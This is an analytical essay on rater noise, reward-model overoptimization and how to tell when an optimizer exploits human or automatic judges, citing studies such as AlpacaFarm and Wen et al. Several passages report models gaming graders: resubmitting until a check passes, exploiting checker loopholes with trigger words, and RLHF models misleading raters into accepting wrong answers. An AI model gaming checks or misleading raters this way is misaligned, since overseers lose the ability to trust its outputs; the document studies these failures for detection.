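One choice in Birnbaum's 2023 study involved an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue marbles. The first gamble paid $10, $9 or $8, depending on the color drawn, and the second paid $8 whatever the color. The first is never worse and usually better. Yet of the 220 students, who each made the choice twice, 34 chose the second gamble both times and 41 chose it once. The inconsistent responses imply an error rate of about 10%. At that rate, only two or three students should have chosen the second gamble twice by accident. Birnbaum estimates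 that 18% truly preferred it. Most of them also favored safe gambles in other choices, and Birnbaum suspects that they had learned to look for the safe option without comparing the prizes.

In an older example, the error comes from the presentation. One gamble offers a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. Another offers an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. The first is better, but according to Birnbaum about 70% of college students choose the second. If the experimenter lists the first gamble's 90% chance of $96 as separate chances of 85% and 5%, and the second gamble's 10% chance of $12 as two separate chances of 5%, the vast majority choose the better gamble. The odds and prizes are the same in both presentations, so nobody has to argue about equal merit to show that the shift is directional. Using a similar pair of tests, Birnbaum and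 Bahra estimated that 86 of their 102 students truly preferred the worse gamble at least some of the time. The median error rate was 17%.

Birnbaum's main subject in 2023 was transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. It matters for reward models too, because a model that gives each answer a single number can't represent a rater whose preferences go in a circle. One set of three gambles paid the following amounts:

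| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $12 | $12 | $2 |
| Y | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Z | $20 | $4 | $4 |

Anyone who chooses the gamble that pays more on most colors will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

Students saw four such sets in each of two sessions, which made 1,760 occasions. Their choices formed a circle on about 9% of occasions at each showing, but they repeated the same circle at both showings on only 41 occasions (2.3%). Most of the circles were probably errors, since one slip can turn an ordinary ranking into a circle. After correcting for error, Birnbaum estimated that about 3% of the preferences were truly circular. This is statistically significant, but Birnbaum thinks it is too small to support a general theory of decisions.

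### One error rate or several?

The estimate of true preferences depends on how raters make errors. Raters might overlook real flaws more often than they imagine flaws, so those who truly approve and those who truly disapprove would have different error rates. Random flips would still balance, because each group flips equally in both directions, but it would be harder to estimate the size of each group.

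Birnbaum gives an invented example with 100 people, of whom 65 choose A twice, 15 choose B twice, 10 switch from A to B, and 10 switch from B to A. With a single error rate, about 82% truly prefer A. With two error rates, any share preferring A from about 65% to 85% fits the data perfectly. In the transitivity study, allowing two error rates did not change the 3%.

An independent reanalysis by Lee (2018), in *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models*, shows how hard it can be to choose between the versions. The data came from 107 people who each made the same two choices between gambles twice. Lee found that a model with a single error rate had only 1.45 times as much support as a model with four, and 3.66 times as much as a model with two. Lee considered this evidence extremely weak and wanted more data before choosing a model.

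### Are repeated verdicts independent?

True-and-error models also led to a dispute over whether a person's repeated choices are independent. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues had tested transitivity with 18 people who made each choice 20 times. Their statistical test used only how often a person chose each gamble in a pair and treated repeated choices as independent draws with fixed probabilities.

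*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) uses a hypothetical person to show what overall choice shares can miss. In 8 of 20 sessions, the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the other 12, every preference is reversed. The preferences form a circle in every session, yet each pair splits 60% to 40% overall. Someone whose ranking is consistent within each session but varies between sessions could produce the same shares, so only the pattern of responses within each session reveals the circles.

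Some people reverse many preferences at once. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, ran three experiments with 136 students in total. In each block, students faced ten choices for each set of gambles, and each choice appeared twice with the positions swapped, giving 20 responses per set. In the first experiment, 10 of 51 students reversed all 20 responses between two blocks while being perfectly consistent within each block. So did 7 of 43 in the second experiment and 1 of 42 in the third.

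If every response were an independent coin toss, the responses in two particular blocks would be exact opposites less than one time in a million. The first experiment had at most about 30,000 pairs of blocks, so chance would be very unlikely to produce even one such reversal. A change of rule explains it better. In one set, the gambles ran from a 50% chance of $100 to a 66% chance of $84, so a student who switched from favoring the larger prize to favoring the better odds would reverse every choice. The gambles were also close in average value, so students had little reason to stick to one ranking.

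### The critique by Cha and colleagues

Birnbaum had also proposed two tests of independence and concluded that the data of Regenwetter and colleagues failed them. One test checks whether the number of reversals between blocks varies too much, and the other whether it grows with the time between them. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), who included Regenwetter, argued in *Reply* that these tests have unknown false-positive rates. When they simulated independent choices, tests meant to have a false-positive rate of 5% had rates between 4.2% and 6.4%. The rate depended on the choice probabilities and seemed to depend even on which gamble the researchers labeled 1 and which 0.

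The criticism of the tests is fair, but the errors are too small to explain the results. By Cha and colleagues' own count, the first test found a violation in 14 of 54 cases (18 people with three sets of gambles each), while a false-positive rate of 5.6% would produce about three. Their observation that no one failed in all three sets, although the sets were interleaved in one session, is weaker evidence than it seems. If each case had an independent 14 in 54 chance of failing, on average fewer than one of the 18 people would fail all three.

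Cha and colleagues also ran an older test that counts how often a person's response to the same pair changes from one showing to the next. Only about 3% of 540 results were significant, no more than chance would produce. Birnbaum replied that this does not test whether responses are independent in the sense that matters. Both can be right. For example, a person's mood might be a coin toss each day and decide all ten of that day's choices. Each choice on its own would then look like an independent coin toss from day to day and pass the older test, even though all ten choices change together.

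Another objection is that true-and-error models allow preferences to change only between blocks, whose boundaries the researcher chooses. In the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, some pairs came up a second time before others had come up once, so it is implausible that preferences changed exactly between blocks. Cha and colleagues show that if preferences can change at any moment, the models can fit any data and so explain nothing.

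Birnbaum replies that showing each choice twice within a block makes the models testable. They predict equal numbers of flips in both directions, so a lopsided result like Jake's can refute them. Birnbaum also rejects the claim that standard true-and-error models treat responses as independent. In these models, errors are independent, but two responses in a block share a true preference. If 63% of true preferences are for B and the error rate is 11%, a person chooses B 60% of the time. Two independent responses would both be B 36% of the time, but the model predicts 50%.

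Birnbaum seems right that the models are testable with this design, but the objection about blocks is still reasonable. Birnbaum and Bahra themselves thought it might be more realistic to assume that preferences change gradually from trial to trial.

### Many flips from one change of mind

Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for rater data, because independent-response and true-and-error models both predict about as many flips in one direction as in the other when nothing changes. A lopsided split is therefore evidence of a change under either model. The estimated error rate depends more on the model, and researchers who report an error rate should set session boundaries before looking at the verdicts.

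The dispute matters most for how much evidence a set of flips provides. McNemar's test treats the 70 flips in the worked example as independent events. Suppose instead that they came from ten raters with seven flips each, and that each rater's flips all went the same way because that rater's standards had changed. If seven raters became more lenient and three became stricter, the counts would be 49 and 21, almost the same as in the example. But the evidence would be equivalent to ten coin tosses that split 7 to 3, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in three.

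An experimenter can guard against this by mixing exact repeats with changed items in every session, so that a passing mood affects both, and by calculating each rater's net shift separately. If each of the ten raters had flipped five times toward the answers with headings and twice away from them, the totals would be 50 and 20. All ten would then lean the same way, which would happen by chance about one time in 500.

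## Does random noise protect a rater against optimization?

Random noise gives a rater some protection because it makes a bias harder to detect and harder to exploit reliably. This protection weakens as verdicts accumulate. The noise itself can also be exploited when someone picks the highest score, discards failures or trains a reward model on too few verdicts.

### Averaging

If k independent verdicts on an item each have a noise variance of σ², their average has a noise variance of σ²/k. The bias stays the same:

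mean squared error of the average = bias² + σ²/k

Irving's procedure can overcome random noise by taking more samples, but more samples don't remove systematic error. For the same reason, adding raters to a panel that favored length made the longer answer win more reliably.

Averaging one person's verdicts also leaves that person's own lasting errors in place. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured how much this matters with 1.2 million guesses from three contests at Dutch casinos. Visitors estimated how many small objects a transparent container held, and many guessed more than once. The mean squared error of the average of t guesses from one person, on a logarithmic scale, was approximately

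a/t + b

Here a is the variance of one person's guesses, and b is the squared error that would remain no matter how many times that person guessed. (Later experiments in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within* used the same curve.) Averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging two guesses from different people. With the effect of learning removed, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as averaging single guesses from one and a half people. This implies that the variance of people's lasting personal errors was about twice that of their random noise.

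Averaging more people's guesses cancels personal errors but not shared ones. The geometric mean of all the guesses, which limits the influence of a few enormous ones, was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. The 2015 mean included 407,622 guesses and was more accurate than only about half of them.

Guesses made close together also had more error in common. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once, and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. Averaging the two reduced the squared error by 16 to 18% when they were entered at once and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. Players chose their own delays, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results suggest that ten verdicts from one rater in one sitting contain less information than the σ²/k formula implies.

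### Picking the highest score

Suppose a model writes ten equally good answers and a rater scores each one once, with unbiased random noise of standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above what that answer deserves, because picking the highest score favors answers whose random errors were positive. With 100 answers the average error in the highest score is about 2.5 points, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

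Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In an example from the 2006 paper that introduced the term, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get nothing. The disappointment shrinks if the options really differ, because the best one is then chosen more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that it shrinks more slowly than the original paper said. When the true values are one point apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 that a faulty simulation had given.

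When the answers are equally good, noise only makes the winner look better than it is. When they differ in quality, noise also makes the choice worse, though the choice is still better than a random pick. Suppose 100 answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the rater's noise has the same standard deviation. The top-scoring answer will score about 3.5 points above average, with about 1.8 points of that from quality and the rest from luck. A rater without noise would pick an answer 2.5 points above average.

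Fresh ratings of the winner remove the lucky error, because the new noise did not affect which answer won. If the developer rescores the top ten and again picks the highest, some luck returns. The developer can also discount the scores. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler and another paper published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the options really differ and pulls each score toward the average accordingly. In the example with 100 answers, half the variance in scores is noise, so the winner's 3.5 points above average should count as about 1.8.

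Selection can also reward a feature that only makes verdicts noisier. Suppose scores for 50 clear answers have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores for 50 ambiguous answers of equal quality have noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest score among the clear answers will be about 1.1 points above average, and the highest among the ambiguous ones about 4.5. An ambiguous answer will almost always win, even if ambiguous answers are a point worse on average. A developer who trains a model on the winners will teach it to write ambiguously. A test for net shift would not detect the problem, because ambiguity doesn't raise the expected verdict. Discounting would help, because it pulls the noisier scores further toward the average.

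### Retrying until something passes

An answer with a 20% chance of passing each review has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten independent tries. An agent that can resubmit its work and discard the failures can therefore rely on noise alone to pass, without knowing the rater's biases.

Retries also make a pass less informative. Suppose a good answer has an 80% chance of passing each review and a bad one has a 20% chance. A single review separates them well, but after ten hidden tries, the good answer is almost certain to have passed at least once and the bad one has an 89% chance of having done so.

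The problem is letting someone other than the reviewer throw away the unfavorable verdicts. If the reviewer keeps all ten verdicts and accepts the answer only if at least six are favorable, the answer's chance of acceptance falls from 89% to 0.6%.

A rater who always gives the same answer the same verdict would stop this kind of retrying, but an agent can change the answer slightly and try again. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, describes such an attack on software tests. In a sample of tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. The attacker gained by searching for gaps in the tests, rather than from random errors.

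### Training with unlimited data

Suppose raters prefer one answer to another with probability p, and someone then reverses a random share ε of the recorded choices. Researchers call this label noise. The recorded preference becomes:

50% + (1 − 2ε)(p − 50%)

As long as ε is below one half, every preference moves toward 50% without crossing it. With unlimited data, a reward model could still learn which answer the raters prefer, but it could also learn their biases, which shrink by the same factor.

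| Labels reversed at random | 80% preference for the better answer becomes | 73% preference for the longer of two equal answers becomes | Comparisons needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 73% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 68% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 65% | 62% | 4 |
| 40% | 56% | 55% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2ε)², an approximation that works best for weak preferences. With 25% noise, an optimizer needs about four times as many comparisons to detect a preference for length, but a developer also needs about four times as many to detect which answers are good.

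Label noise differs from a rater's flip rate, which is 2e(1 − e) for label noise e, by the previous section's formula. Label noise of 25% therefore gives a flip rate of 37.5%. The 32% flip rate of the ten people who compared AI answers corresponds to label noise of about 20%, assuming two options and equally noisy items.

### How luck becomes a fixed error

Real datasets are finite, so some random errors correlate with features of the answers by chance. Suppose raters compare 20 pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair ends with a question. By luck, the raters choose the answer with the question 14 times. A reward model that fits these choices closely will give a closing question about 0.85 extra points. A split of at least 14 to 6 in favor of a given feature happens by chance about 6% of the time, so a model that can track 100 irrelevant features may find several that raters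 appear to favor this strongly.

The raters had no preference for closing questions, and new raters would show this. But the reward model will give a closing question the same extra points every time, so a language model trained to raise its score can add one to every answer. The random noise in the verdicts has become a consistent error that an optimizer can find and exploit. Rescoring with the same reward model doesn't help, because it repeats the error that made the answer win.

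The result is overoptimization, where raising the reward-model score no longer improves outputs, or makes them worse. Researchers often test for it with best-of-n sampling, in which they generate n answers with a language model and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AlpacaFarm* that label noise could make further optimization lower a model's win rate. When they trained models on people's verdicts, the win rate against a reference model rose and then fell as they optimized harder. They reproduced this pattern with 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models and various prompts, after replacing half the training labels with coin tosses, which reverses 25% of labels on average. Training on the verdicts of a single GPT-4 judge without added noise did not reproduce it.

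They removed the variety of annotators and the label noise separately to see which caused the overoptimization. Without label noise, win rates kept rising with more samples, whether they used one judge or all 13. Label noise therefore accounted for most of the overoptimization, though the effect was strongest when the annotators also varied. They also compared noise rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and found that 25% was the lowest that induced overoptimization and that the effect generally grew with the rate.

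The 25% figure comes from one set of about 10,000 comparisons and the amounts of selection that Dubois and colleagues tried, so it isn't a general threshold. Their test also couldn't detect harm from a bias that all the simulated annotators shared, because the same annotators judged the results, without the added noise. These annotators preferred the longer answer 64% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling roughly doubled the average length of answers, from 278 to 570 characters, and any win due to the added length counted as an improvement.

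### Ensembles

If a reward model makes an error by chance, another reward model may not make the same one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the labels, and its scores stood in for the true quality of answers. In one condition, they reversed 25% of the labels.

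They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. With noisy labels, picking the best of up to 12,500 answers by average score still led to overoptimization, but the other two methods prevented it. A large error in an answer's favor by one model can raise the average but not the lowest score.

With PPO, a common algorithm that updates the language model itself, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

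The five models were trained on the same wrong labels, so disagreement among them reveals only errors that they didn't all learn. A preference for length that all the raters shared would be even harder to catch, since every model should learn it. The experiment couldn't test this because the gold model's preferences defined quality.

### Does more data solve the problem?

Both of those studies used language models that are now small and old. In a much larger recent experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

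√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimizer moves the outputs from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100.

The formula resembles the one for the expected maximum of many noisy scores, which also grows with the square root of a logarithm. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log M, because a faster increase risks overoptimization.

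Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels and were more likely when two answers were close in quality. The same formula still fitted well, though slightly less closely, and they suspect that training needs more data for the noise to average out. The result is consistent with AlpacaFarm if the amount of noise a project can tolerate depends on how much data it has and how hard it optimizes. However, Aouad and colleagues chose the best amount of selection using the gold scores, which a developer with only noisy verdicts can't do.

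### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

Wrong labels can damage a reward model much more than its accuracy shows. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons. Reversing 10% reduced accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. A larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

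A smaller gap is not harmful in itself, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Best-of-n sampling gives more direct evidence. As the share of reversed labels increased, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers helped less and less, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. With 50% of labels reversed, it did no better than picking at random. Yet every reward model's own scores kept rising as n grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of eight. This is the optimizer's curse again, so a rising reward-model score is not evidence of better answers.

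Noise also made the small reward model's scores depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, the ordinary correlation was 0.15, though Wu also reports a rank correlation of 0.39. A reward model trained on noisy labels may rely on simple features instead of scoring at random.

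### When the errors aren't random

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied errors closer to those a weak judge would make. Small language models compared the answers of larger ones on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The researchers then trained the larger models with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Allowing larger changes to the model worked better when the comparisons were perfect. When they were unreliable, large changes led to overoptimization, while small changes left the model unable to correct its earlier mistakes.

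Ye and colleagues got better results than DPO by using the judge's comparisons to repair the model's training examples. When the judge preferred the model's answer to the original example, they replaced the example and retrained. This also outperformed DPO when the comparisons came from people working under time pressure. They note that errors in such settings tend to be systematic, so the results don't show how much harm random noise would do alone.

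Training with automatic checkers allows a cleaner comparison. In this method, a program or another model checks each answer, often against a known solution. If the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they multiply the difference in reward between right and wrong answers by

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

When both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5, the same factor by which 25% label noise shrinks a preference. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, but also reduce final accuracy when training time is limited. In one experiment by Lv and colleagues, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% were reversed.

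Errors that the model could trigger did far more damage than random errors. The survey describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a model normally reached 85.6% accuracy on arithmetic tasks. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accepting wrong answers that opened with "Certainly" limited accuracy to 64.3%.

But when a loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Randomness protected the checker in this case because the trick earned too little reward. That protection probably depends on how often the model can solve problems honestly. A model that can solve only one in ten would do better with a trick that works half the time, while a model that can solve most of them would not.

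### Disagreement over safe levels of noise

Two papers seem to disagree about how much error this kind of training can tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that there is no safe threshold and that performance drops measurably when 20 to 30% of labels are wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that in most settings, training with up to 30% wrong labels works nearly as well as training with correct ones, and that Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong.

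Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the wider disagreement to different kinds of noise, but that can't fully explain this case, because both papers replaced correct answers with the model's own mistakes. Part of the dispute seems to be over what counts as a small loss. According to the survey, the first paper's losses averaged 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

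The choice of model matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones, which suggests memorization. Qwen's apparent tolerance also calls for caution, because a score that improves with random rewards is a poor measure of how much noise the training can withstand. In one experiment described in the survey, entirely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions.

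### Correcting the labels

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can adjust training to compensate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that in pairwise comparisons, some lopsided errors are equivalent to ordinary random noise. For example, raters might wrongly favor the first answer more often than the second. If the order of the answers is random, this habit is as likely to help one answer as the other. A preference for length doesn't cancel this way, because it favors the longer answer in either position.

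Other methods estimate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each comparison's label is reversed, based partly on how confidently the model separates the two answers. The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave out suspect labels in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Their method matches the reward model's predictions to the recorded labels on similar answers but can ignore a set share of the data. It drops the labels that fit worst, so the reward model doesn't have to memorize them. The method outperformed earlier ones on several benchmarks.

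Pan and colleagues also used an automated tool to estimate noise in public datasets, and the estimates ranged from 1.44% to 47.77%. The highest figure seems too large to be a rate of random error, because randomly reversing that many labels would shrink every preference to less than a twentieth of its strength. Some of the flagged labels may instead reflect real differences in taste or comparisons that were hard to judge.

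Filtering by consensus could make a shared bias worse. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the other 27% of choices look like errors. A filter that removed them all would leave a dataset in which raters always chose the longer answer.

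## What level of inconsistency would point to exploitation?

A flip rate alone can't show that an optimizer has exploited a rater. It measures how much verdicts vary on exact repeats, but exploitation depends on how verdicts respond to changes in what the rater is shown. Four invented raters illustrate that high and low flip rates can each occur with or without exploitation.

| | No directional shift | Directional shift |
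|---|---|---|
| Low inconsistency | A rater checks dates in an encyclopedia and approves 99% of correct answers, whatever their tone. Flip rate 2%, shift 0. | A rater approves 99% of confident answers and 1% of hesitant ones that are equally good. Flip rate 2%, shift 98 points. |
| High inconsistency | A rater picks at random between two equally warm letters of condolence. Flip rate 50%, shift 0. | A rater picks the longer of two such letters 60% of the time. Flip rate 48%, shift 10 points. |

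Both raters in the top row reverse their verdicts on 2% of exact repeats, but one ignores tone and the other approves almost anything that sounds confident. In the bottom row, the rater who likes long letters is slightly more consistent than the one who picks at random, because any preference makes verdicts more repeatable.

### Why the flip rate can mislead in both directions

Hard items raise the flip rate even without exploitation. The fingerprint examiners described earlier were much less consistent on difficult comparisons, although nobody had optimized the fingerprints to influence their verdicts. For the same reason, the shares of inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM and PluriHarms couldn't have shown exploitation, no matter how high they were.

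An effective exploit can lower the flip rate by making everyone approve. If raters approve a share p of all answers and judge an answer independently each time they see it, their flip rate can't exceed 2p(1 − p). That ceiling is 50% when they approve half the answers, 32% when they approve 80%, and 9.5% when they approve 95%. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after RLHF, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other kinds of misleading language became more common on one benchmark. Someone tracking only flips between "top rating" and "anything lower" would probably have seen the raters become more consistent. Genuinely better answers would also have lowered the flip rate. But an exploit that lifts approval from 20% to 50% can *raise* the flip rate, since the ceiling goes from 32% to 50%.

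Verdicts can also be stable but wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small LLM judges score 300 answers from an old model, GPT-2, three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average scores of nine people (0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen). LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, scoring answers 23 points higher than people did on average, compared with 9.5 points higher for Qwen. The nine people agreed with one another very closely, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap between their scores and the judges'.

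This is evidence of stable inaccuracy, but not yet of a directional shift caused by presentation. An optimizer gains nothing from a judge that adds 23 points to every answer. But the weak correlations suggest that the errors also differ from answer to answer. Because the errors repeat, an optimizer could learn which answers the judge overrates. Tiwari did not identify what those answers have in common. Length explains little, since controlling for it changed the correlations by less than 0.03.

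### What the flip rate does determine

The flip rate determines how small a shift an audit can detect. Suppose an experimenter shows N answers twice, with a feature such as headings added to one version. Each answer counts as +1 if the headings gain it approval, −1 if they lose it approval, and 0 if the verdict stays the same. The average is the net shift, d. If f is the flip rate, the variance of one answer's count is f − d², and since d² is usually small:

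standard error of the net shift ≈ √(f/N)

An experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level when the true shift is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance).

| Flip rate | Detectable shift with 200 pairs | Detectable shift with 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | 3 points | 2,000 |
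| 20% | 9 points | 4 points | 3,900 |
| 30% | 11 points | 5 points | 5,900 |
| 50% | 14 points | 6 points | 9,800 |

These figures assume independent flips and no drift between showings. If the experimenter also subtracts the net shift on an equal number of exact repeats, the standard error grows by a factor of √2. At a flip rate of 30%, the smallest detectable shift with 200 pairs of each kind is then about 15 points, and detecting a 2-point shift takes about 11,800 pairs of each kind.

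A high flip rate makes a small or moderate shift in verdicts easier to miss, so it is a reason to distrust an audit that finds no exploitation. It doesn't make exploitation more likely.

A low flip rate is more informative when the items were changed between ratings than when they were repeated exactly. The net shift in approval can't be larger than the share of verdicts that changed, so if adding headings changes only 3% of verdicts, it can't have shifted approval by more than 3 percentage points in that sample. A low flip rate on exact repeats sets no such limit, because a rater who favors confident answers can do so consistently.

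### Why an optimizer might pursue a shift of 2 points

Suppose adding headings raises an answer's chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to 52%. At a flip rate of 30%, an audit with 200 pairs would detect this effect about 8% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm.

A reward model may learn from far more data than that. The public dataset that Wu used in the label-noise experiments contains about 160,000 comparisons. If only one of the two answers had headings in half of these comparisons, and headings were unrelated to quality, a 52% win rate for the answers with headings would be about 11 standard errors from 50%.

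The optimizer can then use the feature in every answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the strength of optimization with a number, β, where a larger β pushes the model harder toward high-reward responses. In the ideal solution to this kind of training problem, the odds of writing one version of an answer instead of another grow by a factor of

e^(β × difference in reward)

A 52% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.08. If the raters' preference stayed this weak, a model that originally used headings in 10% of its answers would use them in about 20% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 50.

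Small shifts can also add up. If ten unrelated features each add 0.08 to the reward, an answer with all ten will beat one with none of them about 69% of the time, even though an ordinary audit would probably miss each feature.

A 2-point preference for a feature may still do no harm. If raters slightly prefer headings, for example, the result might just be tedious headings on every answer. The preference matters more if it is for a confident tone about doubtful facts, or if the feature replaces something useful.

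### Evidence that would point to exploitation

A good case for exploitation would combine several findings, because each has innocent explanations.

| Finding | What else could cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature causes a larger net shift than exact repeats show | The feature made the answers better, or the experimenter tested many features and reported the largest shift | Establish equal merit separately, then retest the feature on new answers |
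| The shift recurs with fresh raters | The new raters share a sensible taste, or received the same flawed instructions | Give some raters different instructions and ask them for reasons |
| The shift grows as optimization increases | The answers are improving, or raters are becoming more lenient | Mix answers from earlier versions into later sessions |
| Approval rises without better results on items with known answers | The answers became clearer but no more correct, or the model lacked the information it needed to improve | Measure approval of right and wrong answers separately, and check that the model could have solved the task |

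The distinction between right and wrong answers matters because clearer writing can raise approval of both. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to exam problems that most participants could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. Adding an explanation that argued for the AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%.

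Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only weakly, because acceptance of right answers rose much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Each condition had only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so the rise in their acceptance from 54.2% to 58.0% is about half a standard error, and the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one. A clear rise in acceptance of wrong answers, at least as large as the rise for right ones, would be stronger evidence of exploitation.

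Approval may also stop growing while accuracy keeps falling. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from objective to extremely sycophantic (eager to agree and flatter). A simulated user then kept pushing each version toward a wrong or alternative answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, but did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly differently from the one with no special instructions. Someone who looked only for rising approval would have missed the drop in accuracy from 59.6% to 8.7%.

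The lower ratings for the objective version don't prove that people prefer to hear they are right. Naveed and Fain changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks.

### Wen et al. and the acceptance of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for exploitation more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then compared raters' verdicts on outputs from before and after training. Raters had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The story task used two reward models, one trained on verdicts on similar answers and the other on general votes in Chatbot Arena.

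| Task and source of reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Raters who made more errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

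Correctness barely improved. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test, as Wen and colleagues found that model's programs often did.

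No rater saw the same question twice, because Wen and colleagues thought a second look might improve the rater's judgment. The study therefore has no baseline for how often raters change their verdict on the same output. Even so, random inconsistency can't easily explain the results. Both versions of the model were wrong on about 100 questions in each setup, and with one verdict per output, the increases are about 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Raters also did not know which version had produced an output.

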